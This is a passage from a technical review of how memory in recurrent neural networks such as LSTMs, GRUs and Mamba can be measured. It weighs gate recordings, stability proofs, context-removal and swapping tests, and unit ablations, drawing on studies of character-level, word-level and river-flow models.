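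The networks without gates are the most informative in the experiment for interpreting gates. They too formed approximate line attractors, so training can produce this kind of memory without a forget gate, although one of these networks also developed an unstable oscillation. It is unclear whether the LSTMs formed theirs with low forget gates, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not report gate values. The slow direction may have run mainly through cells whose forget gates were near 1.

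*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined a GRU on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the meaning of the next four. The GRU kept a running total of sentiment along one direction with an eigenvalue close to 1, while the effects of "extremely" and "not" faded quickly along other directions. Describing the network with a single timescale would have missed one of these kinds of memory.

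*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) takes the same approach to networks that classify users' requests. For $N$ categories, it describes the stable states as generally forming a set with $N-1$ dimensions, which is a line for two categories and a triangle for three. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, networks trained on the same task have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. So two networks could presumably share a memory mechanism and still produce different gate values.

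This kind of analysis can also miss a value stored in a cell whose output gate is closed, if researchers look only at the hidden state $h_t$. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) notes that the full state of an LSTM is the pair $(h_t, c_t)$, but that researchers commonly treat the hidden state as the main variable. Researchers also have to estimate an LSTM's eigenvalues from the trained network, whereas the eigenvalues of state space models are explicit parameters, as *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out.

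### What gates and weights together can rule out

Although gate values alone can't exclude long memory, gate values and recurrent weights together sometimes can. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a network with the update $h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ *stable* if there is a number $\lambda < 1$ such that

$$\|\phi(h,x) - \phi(h',x)\| \le \lambda\,\|h - h'\|$$

for all states $h$ and $h'$ and all inputs $x$. Whatever the input, one step then shrinks the distance between any two states at least by the factor $\lambda$. If two texts differ only in an opening bracket, the resulting difference in the state is at most $\lambda^k$ times its original size after $k$ more characters. A latch cannot satisfy this condition because its two states stay 1.5 apart forever. A perfect line attractor cannot satisfy it either.

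For an LSTM, Miller and Hardt give conditions on the weights that guarantee stability. Let $F$ be the largest value that any forget gate can reach. For each matrix of weights from the hidden state, add up the absolute values in every row and take the largest sum. The LSTM is stable if these sums are

- below $1-F$ for the input and output gates,
- at most $(1-F)/4$ for the candidate, and
- below $(1-F)^2$ for the forget gate.

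More precisely, the guarantee applies to blocks of several steps, and the block length grows with the logarithm of the number of cells. It covers a single layer with bounded inputs. $F$ also has to hold for every input the network could receive, so the highest recorded value is not enough.

In the latch, $F$ is 0, so the conditions limit the candidate's feedback weight to at most 0.25, and the actual weight is 3. But a network that violates the conditions does not necessarily have long memory. The same unit with a feedback weight of 0.9 also violates them, yet it loses at least a tenth of any difference at every step.

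Miller and Hardt conclude that stable networks have no long-term memory, which is true in the limit but says little about a particular distance unless $\lambda$ is known. They prove that a stable network's state stays within $\varepsilon$ of the state it would have reached from only the last $k$ inputs, provided that

$$k \ge \frac{\log\big(LB/((1-\lambda)\varepsilon)\big)}{\log(1/\lambda)}$$

where $B$ bounds the size of the inputs and $L$ the state's sensitivity to them. With $LB = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives 66 steps for $\lambda = 0.9$, 917 for 0.99 and about 11,500 for 0.999. A stable network with $\lambda = 0.999$ could easily carry a bracket type over 200 characters.

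They also tested how enforcing stability affects performance. After each training update, they adjusted the LSTM's weights to meet the stability conditions, which kept every forget gate below 0.64, a timescale of at most 2.2 steps. The results on music prediction did not change, and the score for labeling words in travel queries fell only from 95.1 to 94.6. Language modeling worsened more, with perplexity on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rising from 95.7 to 113.2. That increase might reflect lost memory, but the conditions also severely restrict the recurrent weights, which could hurt predictions for other reasons.

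Miller and Hardt suspected that the unconstrained language models were stable in practice. Using inputs from the data, they searched for pairs of states whose distance would shrink the least. Even the worst pairs they found moved closer together over about 80 steps in the character-level model and about 100 in the word-level model. A distance can shrink without vanishing, so the models may still have retained some information after that many steps. The search could also have missed worse pairs.

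The proof in *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?* requires much less of the weights, but it excludes only long memory in the statistical sense, in which the covariances between values $k$ steps apart add up to infinity over all $k$. Zhao and colleagues consider a network that generates its own sequence. At each step it adds random noise to its output and takes the result as its next input. The noise is independent from step to step, has finite variance and can take any value. The update must also satisfy

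$$\|\mathcal{M}(s)\| \le a\|s\| + b, \qquad a < 1$$

where $s$ contains the output and the internal state. For an LSTM with inputs scaled to between −1 and 1, it is enough that the forget gates have an upper bound below 1, which any finite weights provide. From every starting point, the network then approaches the same long-run distribution exponentially fast. Its covariances also fall exponentially and have a finite sum, so its memory is short by this definition.

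The latch meets the bound on the forget gate by a wide margin. Suppose that noise flips it once in a million steps on average. The correlation between its present and past sign is then multiplied by $1 - 2 \times 10^{-6}$ at each step. After 200 steps 99.96% of the correlation is left, and after ten million steps almost none. Because this decay is exponential, the latch has short memory in the statistical sense, even though its memory is nearly perfect over any text that a network is likely to read.

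Zhao and colleagues add noise only to the output of their model, but their proof treats the noise as disturbing every part of the state. This difference matters because a latch that takes no input from the noisy output keeps its bit forever. In *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics*, Pathak and Chakraborty (2026) state explicitly that the noise must reach the whole state, in a similar proof for LSTM-based forecasting models. They add vanishingly small noise to the hidden and cell states in the proof and acknowledge that their actual forecasts cover finite stretches without it.

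Zhao and colleagues leave out external input because long-range dependence in the input could carry over to the output. With external input, they prove only that a past input's influence fades exponentially in the simplified LSTM with constant gates. Similarly, when Greaves-Tunnell and Harchaoui fed white noise to trained recurrent language models, including an LSTM, the hidden states did not show long memory.

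*Long-Memory Reservoir Computing for Data-Scarce Dengue Forecasting* (Goswami, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and stay fixed during training. The paper distinguishes statistical long memory from how long an input affects the state. The theorem sets no general limit on that duration.

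## Recordings of gates and cell states in trained networks

### Tasks with known memory demands

Recordings of gates are easiest to interpret when the experimenter designed the task and so knows what the network has to remember, and for how long. The first tests of the forget gate used such tasks. Gers and colleagues made standard benchmark tasks for recurrent networks continual by running sequences together without marking where each one began. The LSTM with forget gates solved these versions easily, while every other algorithm they tried failed, including the LSTM without forget gates.

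One of the tasks used strings from an artificial grammar. Each string has either a T or a P near its start, and the same letter must appear again just before the end, with at least five other symbols in between. A network that predicts the next symbol therefore has to keep one bit for most of the string and then discard it. Gers and colleagues plotted cell states and forget gates along a test stream. One cell was positive while the network had to store a T and negative while it had to store a P. Its forget gate stayed near 1 within the string and fell to 0 at the end, which emptied the cell for the next string. Other forget gates showed only short-term behavior, which suits the grammar's many short-range rules.

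This is good evidence of retention because the cell state differs by letter and the gate resets when the letter stops mattering. The gate alone would have been weaker evidence, since it can be near 1 whether the cell holds a T, a P or nothing. However, the distance is short. A typical string has about a dozen symbols, and a constant gate of 0.95 would still keep more than half of a value over that many steps.

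Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber (2002), in *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks*, studied tasks in which the network has to remember a duration. Their LSTMs learned to distinguish spikes 50 steps apart from spikes 49 steps apart, without shorter training examples to start from, and to generate stable streams of precisely timed spikes. To make this possible, they added *peephole connections*, which feed the cell state directly into the gates. In a standard LSTM, the gates receive information about the cell only through the hidden state, so a cell with a closed output gate can't influence its own gates. This is a problem for a cell that measures time, because its output gate should stay closed until the interval ends and then open in response to the cell state.

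Timing also complicates the interpretation of a forget gate. A cell can measure time by keeping its forget gate at 1 and adding a small amount at every step, or by letting its content decay. Suppose a spike writes 1 into a cell whose forget gate then stays at 0.95. The cell holds 0.081 after 49 steps and 0.077 after 50. Judged by its retention weight, the cell seems to have lost 92% of its content, but the remaining value still shows how long ago the spike came, provided the network can resolve such small differences.

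In *timing-counting-spikes*, a small modern experiment by cybertronai, an LSTM with eight cells received two spikes, 30 to 60 steps apart, and had to produce a third after the same interval. In one test sequence, with spikes at steps 3 and 59, one cell's value rose steadily after the second spike and crossed a threshold at step 115, when the third spike was due. That cell looks like the timer, but the largest peephole weights into output gates belonged to four other cells, so the most visible ramp in the recording may not have triggered the output. Peepholes were also not essential at this scale. Over seven training runs, networks with peepholes hit the exact step in 88.1% of test sequences on average, and networks without them did so in 87.3%.

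### Interpretable cells in character-level models

For ordinary text, nobody knows in advance what a network has to remember. Karpathy and colleagues trained recurrent networks with one to three layers on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and, separately, on the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). They then colored the text by the value of tanh(c) in one cell at a time. One cell started each line at a high value and faded with every character until the next line break, so its value tracked the position in the line. Others turned on inside comments or the condition of an "if" statement, and one grew stronger as the code was indented further.

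The cell that tracked quotations did so for about 230 characters, even though training computed gradients over only 100 steps at a time. The length of the training window is therefore not an upper limit on the network's memory. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned from shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones. This is plausible because a cell that holds its value until the closing mark can work the same way for any length, provided the value doesn't fade too much.

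Some of these cells are better evidence of memory than others. A comment in source code is usually in English and looks unlike code almost everywhere, so a cell could detect one from the last ten characters and stay on for 230 characters without storing any information about how the comment began. Quoted speech in a novel also differs from narration, though less obviously. A stronger test would compare passages with the same recent text, some inside quotation marks and some outside.

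The published examples are also selective, since the networks had hundreds of cells and the examples show the ones that someone could interpret. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, an interactive tool that makes such interpretations easier to check. The user selects a stretch of text, such as the text inside a pair of brackets, and sets a threshold. The tool finds the units that exceed the threshold over that stretch and searches a large dataset for other places where the same units are active together. If the matches are also bracketed text, this supports the interpretation, and if they have nothing in common, the user can drop it. The tool accepts hidden states, cell states or gates, and Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with than hidden states. They write that earlier visual studies found some interpretable patterns "but also significant noise".

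### What saturation plots show

Karpathy and colleagues also recorded the values of all the gates while the networks processed test text. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. For each gate, they computed the share of steps spent in each range and plotted the two shares as a point. A gate that is almost always open appears at the far end of the right-saturated axis, one that is almost always closed appears at the far end of the left-saturated axis, and one that mostly takes intermediate values appears near the origin.

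Karpathy and colleagues found that several forget gates in a three-layer LSTM were right-saturated (close to 1) almost all the time. They concluded that the cells with these gates act as nearly perfect integrators, which remember their values for very long periods. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated (close to 0), so they concluded that no cell works in a purely feed-forward way, without any memory. No output gate was permanently open or closed. Gates in the first layer mostly took intermediate values, while those in the upper two layers were often close to 0 or 1, and the researchers struggled to explain this difference.

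The threshold of 0.9 is too low to support the conclusion about integrators. A constant gate of 0.9 leaves 0.5% of a value after 50 steps. To keep half of a value for the 230 characters of the long quotation, the gate would have to average about 0.997. The right-saturated range therefore includes both cells that lose most of their content within ten or twenty characters and cells that could hold it for thousands.

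The share of time a gate spends in that range also doesn't determine how long the cell holds information. Suppose a forget gate is at 1 for 99% of characters and at 0 for the rest. If the resets are evenly spaced, the cell holds nothing for more than 100 characters, but if they all fall in one short passage, it could hold a value for most of the book. The quotation cell shows that some cells hold information for a long time, but that evidence comes from the cell state rather than the gates.

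The absence of left-saturated gates does not show that every cell has a useful memory. A forget gate fixed at 0.3 would never count as left-saturated, but only 2.7% of a value in the cell state would remain after three steps. A permanently closed forget gate would not prove that a cell lacks a useful memory either, since the cell can still hold a bit through its hidden state.

A third inference concerns the GRU. In the form that Karpathy and colleagues used, it computes

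$$h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W_x x_t + W_g\,(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big)$$

The update gate $z$ determines how much of its old state the unit replaces, so here a value near 0 means that the unit keeps most of that state. The reset gate $r$ determines how much of the old state enters the new candidate $\tilde h$. In the first layer of a three-layer GRU, the update gates were rarely below 0.1 and the reset gates almost never above 0.9. Karpathy and colleagues took this as a sign that the layer operates in a purely feed-forward way and barely uses its previous state.

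But the layer would make little use of its past only if its update gates were near 1 and its reset gates near 0, and the plots show only that the update gates are not near 0 and the reset gates are not near 1. With an update gate of 0.15, about 20% of a value remains after ten characters through the direct path alone. An update gate of exactly 1 removes that path, but with a reset gate of 0.5, a unit with a weight of 6 to itself can still act as a latch. The first layer may well have used little of its past, but showing this would require examining the weights or testing the effect of changing the previous state.

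### The comparison with a 20-character model

Karpathy and colleagues also compared the networks' overall losses with those of $n$-gram models with various lengths of context. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct character. On *War and Peace*, the best recurrent network, a three-layer GRU, had a loss of 1.077, and the best LSTM had a loss of 1.082. The $n$-gram model with 20 characters of context had a loss of 1.195. The GRU's loss corresponds to a typical probability of 34%, and the $n$-gram model's to 30%. On the Linux code, the best LSTM had a loss of 0.840, compared with 0.889 for the 20-character model.

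Karpathy and colleagues called this "weak evidence" that the networks use information from more than 20 characters back, because the statistical method behind the $n$-gram models was designed for words and may not suit characters. The *War and Peace* result also calls for caution because the $n$-gram model reached 1.194 with seven characters of context and did not improve with more. Long strings rarely recur exactly in a novel, so a model that counts them gains little from a longer window. The recurrent network's whole advantage could have come from making better use of the last 20 characters. Code repeats itself more, and on the Linux data the $n$-gram model kept improving, from 0.982 with seven characters to 0.889 with 20. This makes the Linux comparison fairer, although the gap is also smaller.

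Their analysis of errors also suggests that much of a network's performance depends on nearby text. They counted an error whenever the model gave the correct character a probability below 0.5, which the best LSTM did for 42% of the test characters in *War and Peace*. In 18% of these cases, at least one $n$-gram model with nine or fewer characters of context gave the correct character a probability above 0.5. A much smaller LSTM, with a twenty-sixth of the parameters, made about 44,000 more errors than the best one, and errors that the $n$-gram models could fix made up 81% of the difference. A lower loss is therefore poor evidence of a longer memory, even when comparing two LSTMs trained on the same text.

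Individual characters provide better evidence. In *War and Peace*, a line break comes about every 70 characters, and a model probably needs information about the current line's length to predict one. The LSTM predicted line breaks clearly better than the 20-character model did, and the cell that fades over each line is a plausible mechanism. Since the cell's recorded values and the LSTM's advantage are both related to line length, the network probably uses the cell, although the recordings do not show how much its predictions depend on that cell.

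### Timescales in word-level models

Mahto and colleagues estimated a timescale for each unit from its average forget gate instead of using thresholds. In a standard three-layer LSTM language model trained on the Penn Treebank, the estimates ranged from almost 0 to about 150 words, and more than 90% were below 10 words.

The 90% figure makes it doubtful that long memory is spread across most cells. The network as a whole may still retain information for more than ten words, because averages can hide long retention and a few long-lived units can be enough to carry distant information.

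To test whether the gates reflect the training data, Mahto and colleagues trained the same network on a control corpus of the same size. They generated this corpus one word at a time, using only the frequencies with which one word follows another in the Penn Treebank, so words before the current one don't help predict the next. They then compared the network's timescales with various theoretical distributions. The best fit was a narrow peak at half a word, which corresponds to a forget gate of about 0.14. For the network trained on real text, the best fit was an inverse gamma distribution, as their theory predicted.

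This control is useful because the architecture is the same in both cases, so the difference in forget gates must come from the text. It is weaker evidence about long distances, because the control corpus lacks every dependency that goes beyond neighboring words, including those between words three or four places apart. These short dependencies probably account for much of the difference, since over 90% of timescales are below ten words.

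Mahto and colleagues then fixed the timescales before training, in two of the three layers. They gave half of the first layer's units a timescale of 3 words and the other half 4. In the second layer, they drew the timescales from an inverse gamma distribution, which put about 80% of them below 20 words and the rest as high as the thousands. They did this by fixing the biases of the forget and input gates. The gates could still respond to the input, and the third layer learned its biases as usual. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 61.40 to 59.69, mostly because of rarer words:

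| Occurrences of the word in training | Perplexity, learned timescales | Perplexity, fixed timescales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 6.82 | 6.84 | +0.3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 27.77 | 27.14 | −2.3% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 184.19 | 176.11 | −4.4% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2,252.50 | 2,100.89 | −6.7% |
| All words | 61.40 | 59.69 | −2.8% |

The improvement was consistent over five training runs, in which perplexity averaged 61.64 with learned timescales and 59.63 with fixed ones. Results on Wikipedia articles were similar. Mahto and colleagues attribute the pattern to long memory because earlier research found that rare words depend more on distant context, while common words such as "the" depend mainly on their neighbors. The argument is indirect because the table sorts words by frequency, not by their distance from the context that helps predict them. The new model also had fixed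 short timescales in its first layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the long ones.

Their experiment with two types of brackets is more direct because the distance between an opening bracket and its partner is known. They trained single-layer LSTMs on sequences of up to 200 brackets and counted a sequence as correct only if every prediction was right. Fixed timescales raised the share of correct sequences from 91.7% to 93.8%. Both versions did well when every bracket was within 75 steps of its partner. At longer distances, the version with fixed timescales got 5 to 10% more sequences right.

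The timescales that the network learned fitted an inverse gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 1.4, under which about one unit in 800 has a timescale above 100 words. Of the shape parameters that Mahto and colleagues tried for the second layer, 0.56 gave the best predictions on real text, and it puts about one unit in 12 above 100 words. The network thus did better with many more long timescales than it had learned by itself, which fits the finding that gates very near 1 are slow to learn. Recorded gates may therefore understate how much memory would have helped.

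The fixed timescales also made it possible to check the recordings. After training, the timescales estimated from the average forget gates correlated strongly with the assigned ones across all 1,150 units of the second layer. When Mahto and colleagues removed a word from the input, the resulting difference in the cell states faded more slowly in groups of units with longer assigned timescales. At least in this model, then, groups of units with higher average forget gates retain information longer, even if the timescale in words is only approximate.

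### Snowpack in models of river flow

In physical systems, unlike in text, researchers can compare a network's memory with a real store. In a cold river basin, snow that falls in December may not reach the river until April, so a network that predicts the river's flow from the weather does better if it tracks how much snow has built up. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, examined LSTMs trained for this purpose in two basins, one with snow and one without. The networks learned from weather records and river flow, without data on snow, but in the snowy basin they developed cell states that behaved like a snowpack.

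A cell of this kind needs a forget gate very close to 1, since with daily steps a gate of 0.99 leaves only 30% of December's snow after 120 days. The gate does not have to fall in spring, because the cell can also empty itself by writing negative values while the snow melts. If it does, the forget gate stays near 1 all year. A recording of the gate would then show that the cell can store something for months, but only the cell state would show the snow accumulating and melting.

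A correlation between a cell's value and the snowpack does not prove that the cell represents snow, because both follow the seasons. A cell that tracked the average temperature of the past two months would also change slowly over the winter and could correlate with the snowpack in most years. Unusual years, such as those with a cold, dry winter, can separate the two explanations. Little snow accumulates in such a winter, so the value of a cell that represents snow should stay low, while a cell that represents temperature should behave as it does in any cold winter.

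### What recordings alone can establish

A complete recording of one cell's forget gate gives the exact retention weights but doesn't show what the cell retained. To find that out, researchers also need to record the cell state over many passages with similar recent text but different distant text. If the cell state varies reliably with the distant text, the cell retains information about it.

Recordings are much weaker evidence that a network uses or benefits from what it stores, as a failure of Karpathy and colleagues' best LSTM illustrates. In the sentence "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", the first "Mary" should make the second easier to predict. But when the LSTM mispredicted the letters of a name the first time, it almost always made nearly the same errors the second time. Karpathy and colleagues estimated that 6% of its errors fell in words that had already appeared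 in the recent text. The two names in the example are only nine characters apart, a short distance for a network that could track a quotation for 230. A forget gate near 1 could mean that the network kept the letters of the first "Mary" without using them, or that it never stored them in a usable form.

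## Experiments that remove context or disable units

To find out whether a network uses what it stores, researchers have to change the input or the network and measure the effect on the output. They can cut, shuffle or swap the distant text, or they can disable a unit or clamp a gate, which means forcing it to a chosen value.

### Cutting and shuffling the distant text

In the simplest test, an experimenter runs a trained network on a long text and records the probability it gives to each next word. Then, for each word, the experimenter restarts the network with an empty memory, feeds it only the $n$ words before that word and records the probability again. If the correct words become less probable on average, the network benefited from the missing text. Any change in the probabilities, even one that makes the correct words more probable, shows that the network used that text.

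In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) ran this test on a three-layer LSTM language model, giving it between 5 and 1,000 tokens of context. Perplexity was only about 1% higher than with unlimited context once the model had 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank, or 250 on Wikitext-2. They therefore put its effective context at about 200 tokens. Changing the size of the network or the length of its training window changed the perplexity but not this pattern.

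An average increase of 1% in perplexity can come from large effects on a few words. If the whole increase came from one word in a hundred, the probability of that word would fall to 37% of its previous value. Khandelwal and colleagues found large differences between words. For words that occurred at least 800 times in the training data, text more than 50 tokens back made no difference to the model's predictions, while predicting rarer words required more than 200 tokens of context. Predictions of determiners such as "the" depended only on the last 10 tokens.

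They then kept 300 tokens of context and changed the order of the words. Shuffling or reversing a stretch of 20 tokens raised the loss a lot when the stretch was within the most recent 20 tokens, and very little when it was further back. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back did not change the loss. Replacing those words with random text still raised it, so the model's predictions benefited from the identity of the distant words but not from their order.

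A test of copying gave similar results. For words that had appeared earlier in the text but not within the last 50 tokens, removing everything beyond 50 tokens raised perplexity by 12%, while deleting only the earlier occurrences of the word raised it by 2%. The model seems to have predicted such words mainly from the general topic. For words that had appeared within the last 50 tokens, deleting the earlier occurrences raised perplexity more (almost 9%) than removing everything beyond 50 tokens (about 3.5%).

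These tests give the network input of a kind it never saw in training. An LSTM that starts in mid-sentence with an empty memory, or reads 250 shuffled words, may predict badly just because the input is unfamiliar. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their measured losses as upper bounds. To show how large the effect could be, they compare their model, whose perplexity rose by 25% when it was limited to 13 tokens of context, with an LSTM that Chelba and colleagues trained in 2017 to work with only 13 tokens. That LSTM's perplexity was just 8% above that of a model with unlimited context. The 8% estimates how much the earlier text improves prediction over a network that has learned to do without it, while the 25% reflects how much an ordinary network depends on that text, plus any increase caused by the unfamiliar input.

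Unfamiliar input normally makes predictions worse, so the negative results are more reliable than the positive ones. The shuffling test is good evidence that, on average, the model didn't benefit from word order beyond 50 tokens. It doesn't rule out exceptions such as brackets, which are too rare to affect the average much. The state could also retain the order without the network using it.

The result also helps in judging gate evidence, because Mahto and colleagues estimated timescales from the gates of an LSTM with the same published design, trained on the same Penn Treebank. Most of those timescales were below 10 words, yet cutting the context to 100 words still measurably hurt performance. This fits the idea that a few long-lived units can carry distant information.

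In newer recurrent models, the full text can be the unfamiliar input. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied Mamba and Mamba-2, state space models that update their memory by a linear rule, along with other designs. They defined *effective remembrance* as the change in the predicted probabilities $q$ when the model loses the first $t$ tokens of a text:

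$$\mathrm{EffRem}_T(t) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v} \big|\,q(v \mid x_{0:T}) - q(v \mid x_{t:T})\,\big|$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. A value of 0 means the missing tokens had no influence on the prediction, and 1 is the maximum. Because the formula does not depend on which token was correct, it measures how much the missing tokens change the prediction, not whether they improve it.

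The Mamba models had trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, always starting with an empty memory. On texts of 8,192 tokens, removing even the earliest tokens greatly changed the predictions of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model's perplexity got worse beyond the training length, so the influence of the distant text was harmful, though a test that measured only influence would have rated the model's long-range memory as excellent. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute the harm to states that the model reaches only on long texts and therefore never learned to handle. They continued training for 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, and started each text from the state left by a different text. Perplexity then stayed low on long texts, and the earliest tokens had much less influence. A Mamba-2 model with this extra training also did better on a benchmark of reasoning over long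 texts, which suggests that it had not just learned to ignore all distant text.

### Swapping the distant text

Swapping the earlier text instead of removing it avoids most of the unfamiliarity, because the network reads ordinary text throughout. The experimenter takes two passages that begin differently and end with the same words. The network's states differ when the shared words begin, then gradually converge. The longer a unit's activity differs between the two passages, the longer that unit retains something about the earlier text.

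In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) applied this method to an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. They chose 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* that contain a comma followed by "and". They kept the text after that point, which was always longer than 25 words, and replaced the text before it with 30 random segments from elsewhere in the novel. For each unit in the second layer, they calculated the average difference in activity at every shared word and fitted a smooth curve. The unit's timescale was the number of words until the difference had fallen by half.

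Of the 635 units with usable curves, about 70% had timescales under 3 words and about 13% had timescales over 7. Some units' activations still differed clearly between contexts after 20 shared words. Most units in a character-level LSTM also had short timescales, with 63% under 3 characters, but one took 50 characters to lose half of the difference. The word-level network's timescales were similar on Wikipedia text (correlation 0.82).

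The timescales varied within a text, however. When the swapped text ended with a full stop, most units showed timescales near zero, as if the network cleared much of its memory between sentences. Chien and colleagues also tried shuffling the earlier words instead of swapping them. Most units had similar timescales either way, but a few, nearly all of them with long timescales, kept the difference for longer after a swap than after a shuffle. These units may depend on coherent text, not just on which words occurred.

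The swap measures only retention, and a unit's activity can stay different for 20 words without affecting any prediction. The swap also doesn't identify what the unit retains, because the two beginnings differ in many ways, including topic and grammar. The measured activity comes from the hidden state, so the swap misses cell-state values that closed output gates keep out of it. A difference that has fallen by half may still be large enough to affect predictions.

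Comparing these timescales with those read from gates requires converting the time to halve into the time to shrink by a factor of $e$. If the difference decays exponentially, a halving time of 7 words corresponds to a timescale of about 10 words. About 13% of the units that Chien and colleagues measured would then have timescales above 10 words, compared with fewer than 10% of the units in the standard network of Mahto and colleagues.

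That is surprisingly close, but the networks and their training data differ, and a similar distribution doesn't mean that the two methods would pick out the same units. Neither group made the comparison. Chien and colleagues analyzed the weights that lead from units to gates but did not derive timescales from the gate values, and Mahto and colleagues compared their gate timescales with the results of Khandelwal and colleagues. Applying both methods to every unit of one network would be a fairly easy way to test whether they agree.

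### Disabling units

The same Wikipedia-trained LSTM had already provided the strongest case for reading memory from gates. An English verb must agree with its subject even if another noun comes between them, as in "the boy near the cars greets the guy". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) gave the model many such sentences up to the verb. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Then they repeated the test with each unit disabled in turn by fixing its activity at zero.

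Two units in the second layer stood out. Disabling unit 988 damaged agreement with singular subjects, and disabling unit 776 damaged agreement with plural ones:

| Text before the verb | Disabled unit | Accuracy, intact network | Accuracy, unit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 988 | 91.2% | 54.0% |
| the boys near the car | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
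| the boys near the car kindly | 776 | 99.2% | 63.7% |
| the boys near Pat | 776 | 68.9% | 39.9% |

In sentences where the two nouns differed in number, only disabling unit 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around 50%, the level expected from guessing. In simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", disabling either unit lowered accuracy by less than 10%. On a set of sentences from real text, disabling unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while disabling unit 988 again changed it by less than 10%.

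The gates of both units behave as they should if the units store grammatical number. When the subject arrives, the forget gate drops and clears the cell, and the input gate opens if the noun has the number that the unit tracks. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the second noun can't overwrite the number of the first. The output gate opens just before the verb. The only exception is that the input gate doesn't close fully until one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the number.

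The case is strong because the gates are only part of the evidence. The cell state holds a steady value that depends on the subject's number, and the unit's outgoing weights push singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions. Ablating (disabling) the unit also makes the network's predictions worse. However, Lakretz and colleagues found the two units by ablation and examined their gates afterwards. A search for high forget gates might have missed them, because their forget gates are high only between subject and verb.

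The number units' gates have to open and close at the right words, and a third unit, 1150, seems to help with this. Its activity stays high from the subject to the verb and then drops, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between. Its weights push the forget gates of the two number units toward 1 and their input gates toward 0. These weights are between 7 and 16 standard deviations from the average of the other weights into the same gates. How long a number unit holds its value therefore depends partly on another cell's memory, which reaches it through the hidden state.

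One problem with ablation is that zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. Unit 988 holds a strongly negative value after a singular subject. After a plural subject its input gate stays closed, so its value is probably closer to zero. Fixing the unit at zero would then give the rest of the network roughly the signal for a plural subject. That would explain why removing unit 988 lowers accuracy only on sentences with singular subjects, and why accuracy can fall below 50% without unit 776.

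An ablation can also have no effect because other units compensate. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten units that track the grammatical number of the latest noun. In simple sentences the latest noun is the subject, so these units are enough to choose the right verb form. Disabling all ten lowered accuracy in simple sentences more than disabling random sets of the same size did. These units may also explain some of the intact network's errors, because the long-range units usually held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb form.

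Disabling an essential part of a network harms its performance on every task, including those that need memory. In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) gave a small Mamba model a six-digit number, followed by hundreds of tokens of filler, and asked for the number back. They repeated the test for each of the 24 layers, holding only that layer's memory at zero. Accuracy dropped notably for five layers (0, 7, 13, 16 and 17). When the memory of layer 0 or layer 17 was held at zero, the model never recalled the number, even in the shortest texts, which were about 600 tokens long.

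Other measurements suggested that layers 16 and 17 hold information for a long time. For example, they react less to the start of a new sentence than the layers around them. But layer 0 processes the text first, so every later layer may need it for any task. Yamamoto and colleagues warn that the five layers may be essential to language processing in general. Repeating the test with the number only a few tokens back would help to show whether the layers are needed for long-range memory or for language processing in general. In the agreement experiment, the simple sentences serve as this control, and the same ablations barely affected them.

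Disabling groups of units can test whether units with long timescales matter most for distant information. Mahto and colleagues did this in the LSTM whose timescales they had fixed in advance through the gate biases. They sorted the second layer's units by timescale and disabled 50 at a time. Disabling units with timescales of 20 to 300 words hurt the prediction of rare words most, while disabling those with timescales below one word hurt the most common words. This links units' gate timescales to their effect on prediction, although word rarity is again only an indirect measure of dependence on distant information.

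Chien and colleagues disabled ten units with very long timescales, which they called integrators. Averaged over all words, this did less damage than disabling ten random units, and at the last word of a sentence it did only slightly more. They also disabled a separate group of nine "controller" units, which all had strong connections to other units' gates and many of which had medium or long timescales. This did more damage than disabling random units overall, but less at the ends of sentences. A long timescale alone was therefore a poor guide to how much a unit contributed.

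### Why the number units seem to forget after three words

The swapping method gives the two number units timescales of only about 3 words, ranking them 129th among the 635 units. Unit 1150 has a timescale of about 7 words and ranks 64th. These short timescales and the units' role in long-range agreement can both be correct, even though they seem to conflict.

The subject and verb in the agreement test are close together, with only three words between them in "the boy near the cars greets" and four if there is an adverb. The dependency counts as "long-range" because of the noun in between, which would mislead a network that remembered only the latest noun. A unit can pass this test without holding information for ten words.

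The swapping method also tests the units at a point where they should discard earlier information, because the shared text begins after a comma and "and", where a new clause usually starts. If the text continues with "the old man laughs", a number unit should replace the previous subject's number with the new one at "man". From then on it holds the same value whatever came before the comma, so the difference disappears after three words. A unit that kept the old number for longer would be worse at agreement.

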